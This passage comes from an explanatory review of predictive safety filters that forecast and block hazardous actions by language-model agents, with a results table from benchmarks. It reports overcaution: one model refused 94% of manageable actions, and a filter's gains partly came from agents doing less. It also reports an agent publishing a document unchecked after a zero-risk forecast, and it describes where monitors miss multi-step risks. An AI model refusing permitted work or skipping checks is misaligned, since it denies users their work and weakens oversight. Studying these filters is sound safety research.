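Warning the agent at the strictest threshold was safer and more productive than stopping it at θ = 0.5. But a warning leaves the next action to the same model that proposed the hazardous one, so it can't replace a fallback when a single failure would be catastrophic.

Pandya and colleagues show why the forecaster and fallback should be trained together. They compared ReGuard with a classifier that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. When this classifier ended each run at its first warning, the car rarely crashed, but it reached its goal no more often than without a filter. Adding a learned recovery policy barely helped, because the classifier's warnings came too late for the policy to use.

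If the agent only advises a person, the fallback is also advice. In one version of the driving task, ReGuard warned a simulated driver, played by another language model, and the failure rate fell from 55% to 25%. When the driver was instructed to follow only urgent advice, the failure rate fell less, from 68% to 57%. ReGuard received the correct steering action in advance, so these results measure its ability to persuade the driver but not to choose the right action.

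### The cost of looking ahead

SafePred roughly tripled the agent's average latency and nearly doubled its use of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. A filter that checked actions without predicting their long-term effects was just as slow, so much of the delay probably comes from consulting a second model and retrying. *DreamGuard* (2026) also notes that using a language model to look ahead for every action can take a lot of computation.

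ProbGuard is much faster because it can calculate the probabilities in advance. It took less than 50 milliseconds per decision in the household tasks and about 100 in the driving tasks. Training is the most time-consuming part of ReGuard, taking 66 hours on one graphics card for driving and 150 for shopping.

### General knowledge without calibration

A language model's training text describes many dangers that no robot's training data includes. The model can therefore predict that deleting logs will hamper a later audit without being given an example. In the shopping test, GPT-4o kept the cart within budget from seven of eight starting carts with no extra training, matching ReGuard. Pandya and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did well because online shopping is common in its training text.

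However, knowledge of dangers doesn't make a model's risk estimates reliable. In the driving task, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning caught 92% of hazards but refused 94% of the actions that the best available fallback could have handled. Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, accepted 95% of hazards.

Conformal calibration could set a threshold for such a model, but the test sets yield too few hazards. OS-Harm produced 13 tasks with a violation, and with one hazard from each, the lowest possible tolerance is 1/14, or about 7%. ProbGuard's probabilities are also based on too little data. Wang, Wei and colleagues calculated that a formal guarantee for the household tasks would require between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs, but they used 30 per task.

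The tests are also set up in ways that favour the filters. Chen and colleagues took SafePred's safety rules from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so the rules already covered the kinds of violation being tested. They also trained a smaller version on examples from OS-Harm and then tested it on OS-Harm.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of filter with newer models in simulated office workflows and household tasks. The filter could block an action and ask the agent to revise it. Each cell in the table gives the result without the filter, then with it. The workflow scores run from 0 to 100.

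| Agent | Workflow safety | Workflow completion | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The filter made every agent safer in the workflows, but only one agent completed more household tasks safely. The filter also multiplied the tokens used per task by 6.3 in the workflows and 3.2 in the household tasks. The forecasts often missed risks more than one step ahead, even when their overall accuracy stayed high.

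Some of the safety gain may come from the agent doing less rather than from the forecasts, since an agent that gets almost nothing done has few opportunities to break a rule. Zhao and colleagues reversed the filter's output, so that it blocked actions classified as safe and allowed those classified as risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, higher than with the correct output, while its completion score fell to 13.7.

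Replacing the forecasts with the results of running each action in a copy of the environment gave Qwen a safety score of 84.7, no better than with the forecasts. Knowing the immediate result of an action evidently isn't enough to prevent violations later in the task. Agents can also misuse a forecast. In one workflow, the agent took a prediction of zero risk as confirmation and published a document without checking it further.

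These results suggest that a language model is useful for identifying what might go wrong, but they don't justify treating its score as a probability of harm. They all come from simulations, benchmarks and recorded test runs, so they don't show how often a filter misses hazards when an agent does real work for its users. A builder could start collecting that data by running the filter without letting it block anything, while a person approves each of the agent's actions. The builder could then count misses, where the filter would have allowed an approved action that later caused harm, and false refusals, where it would have blocked a harmless one.
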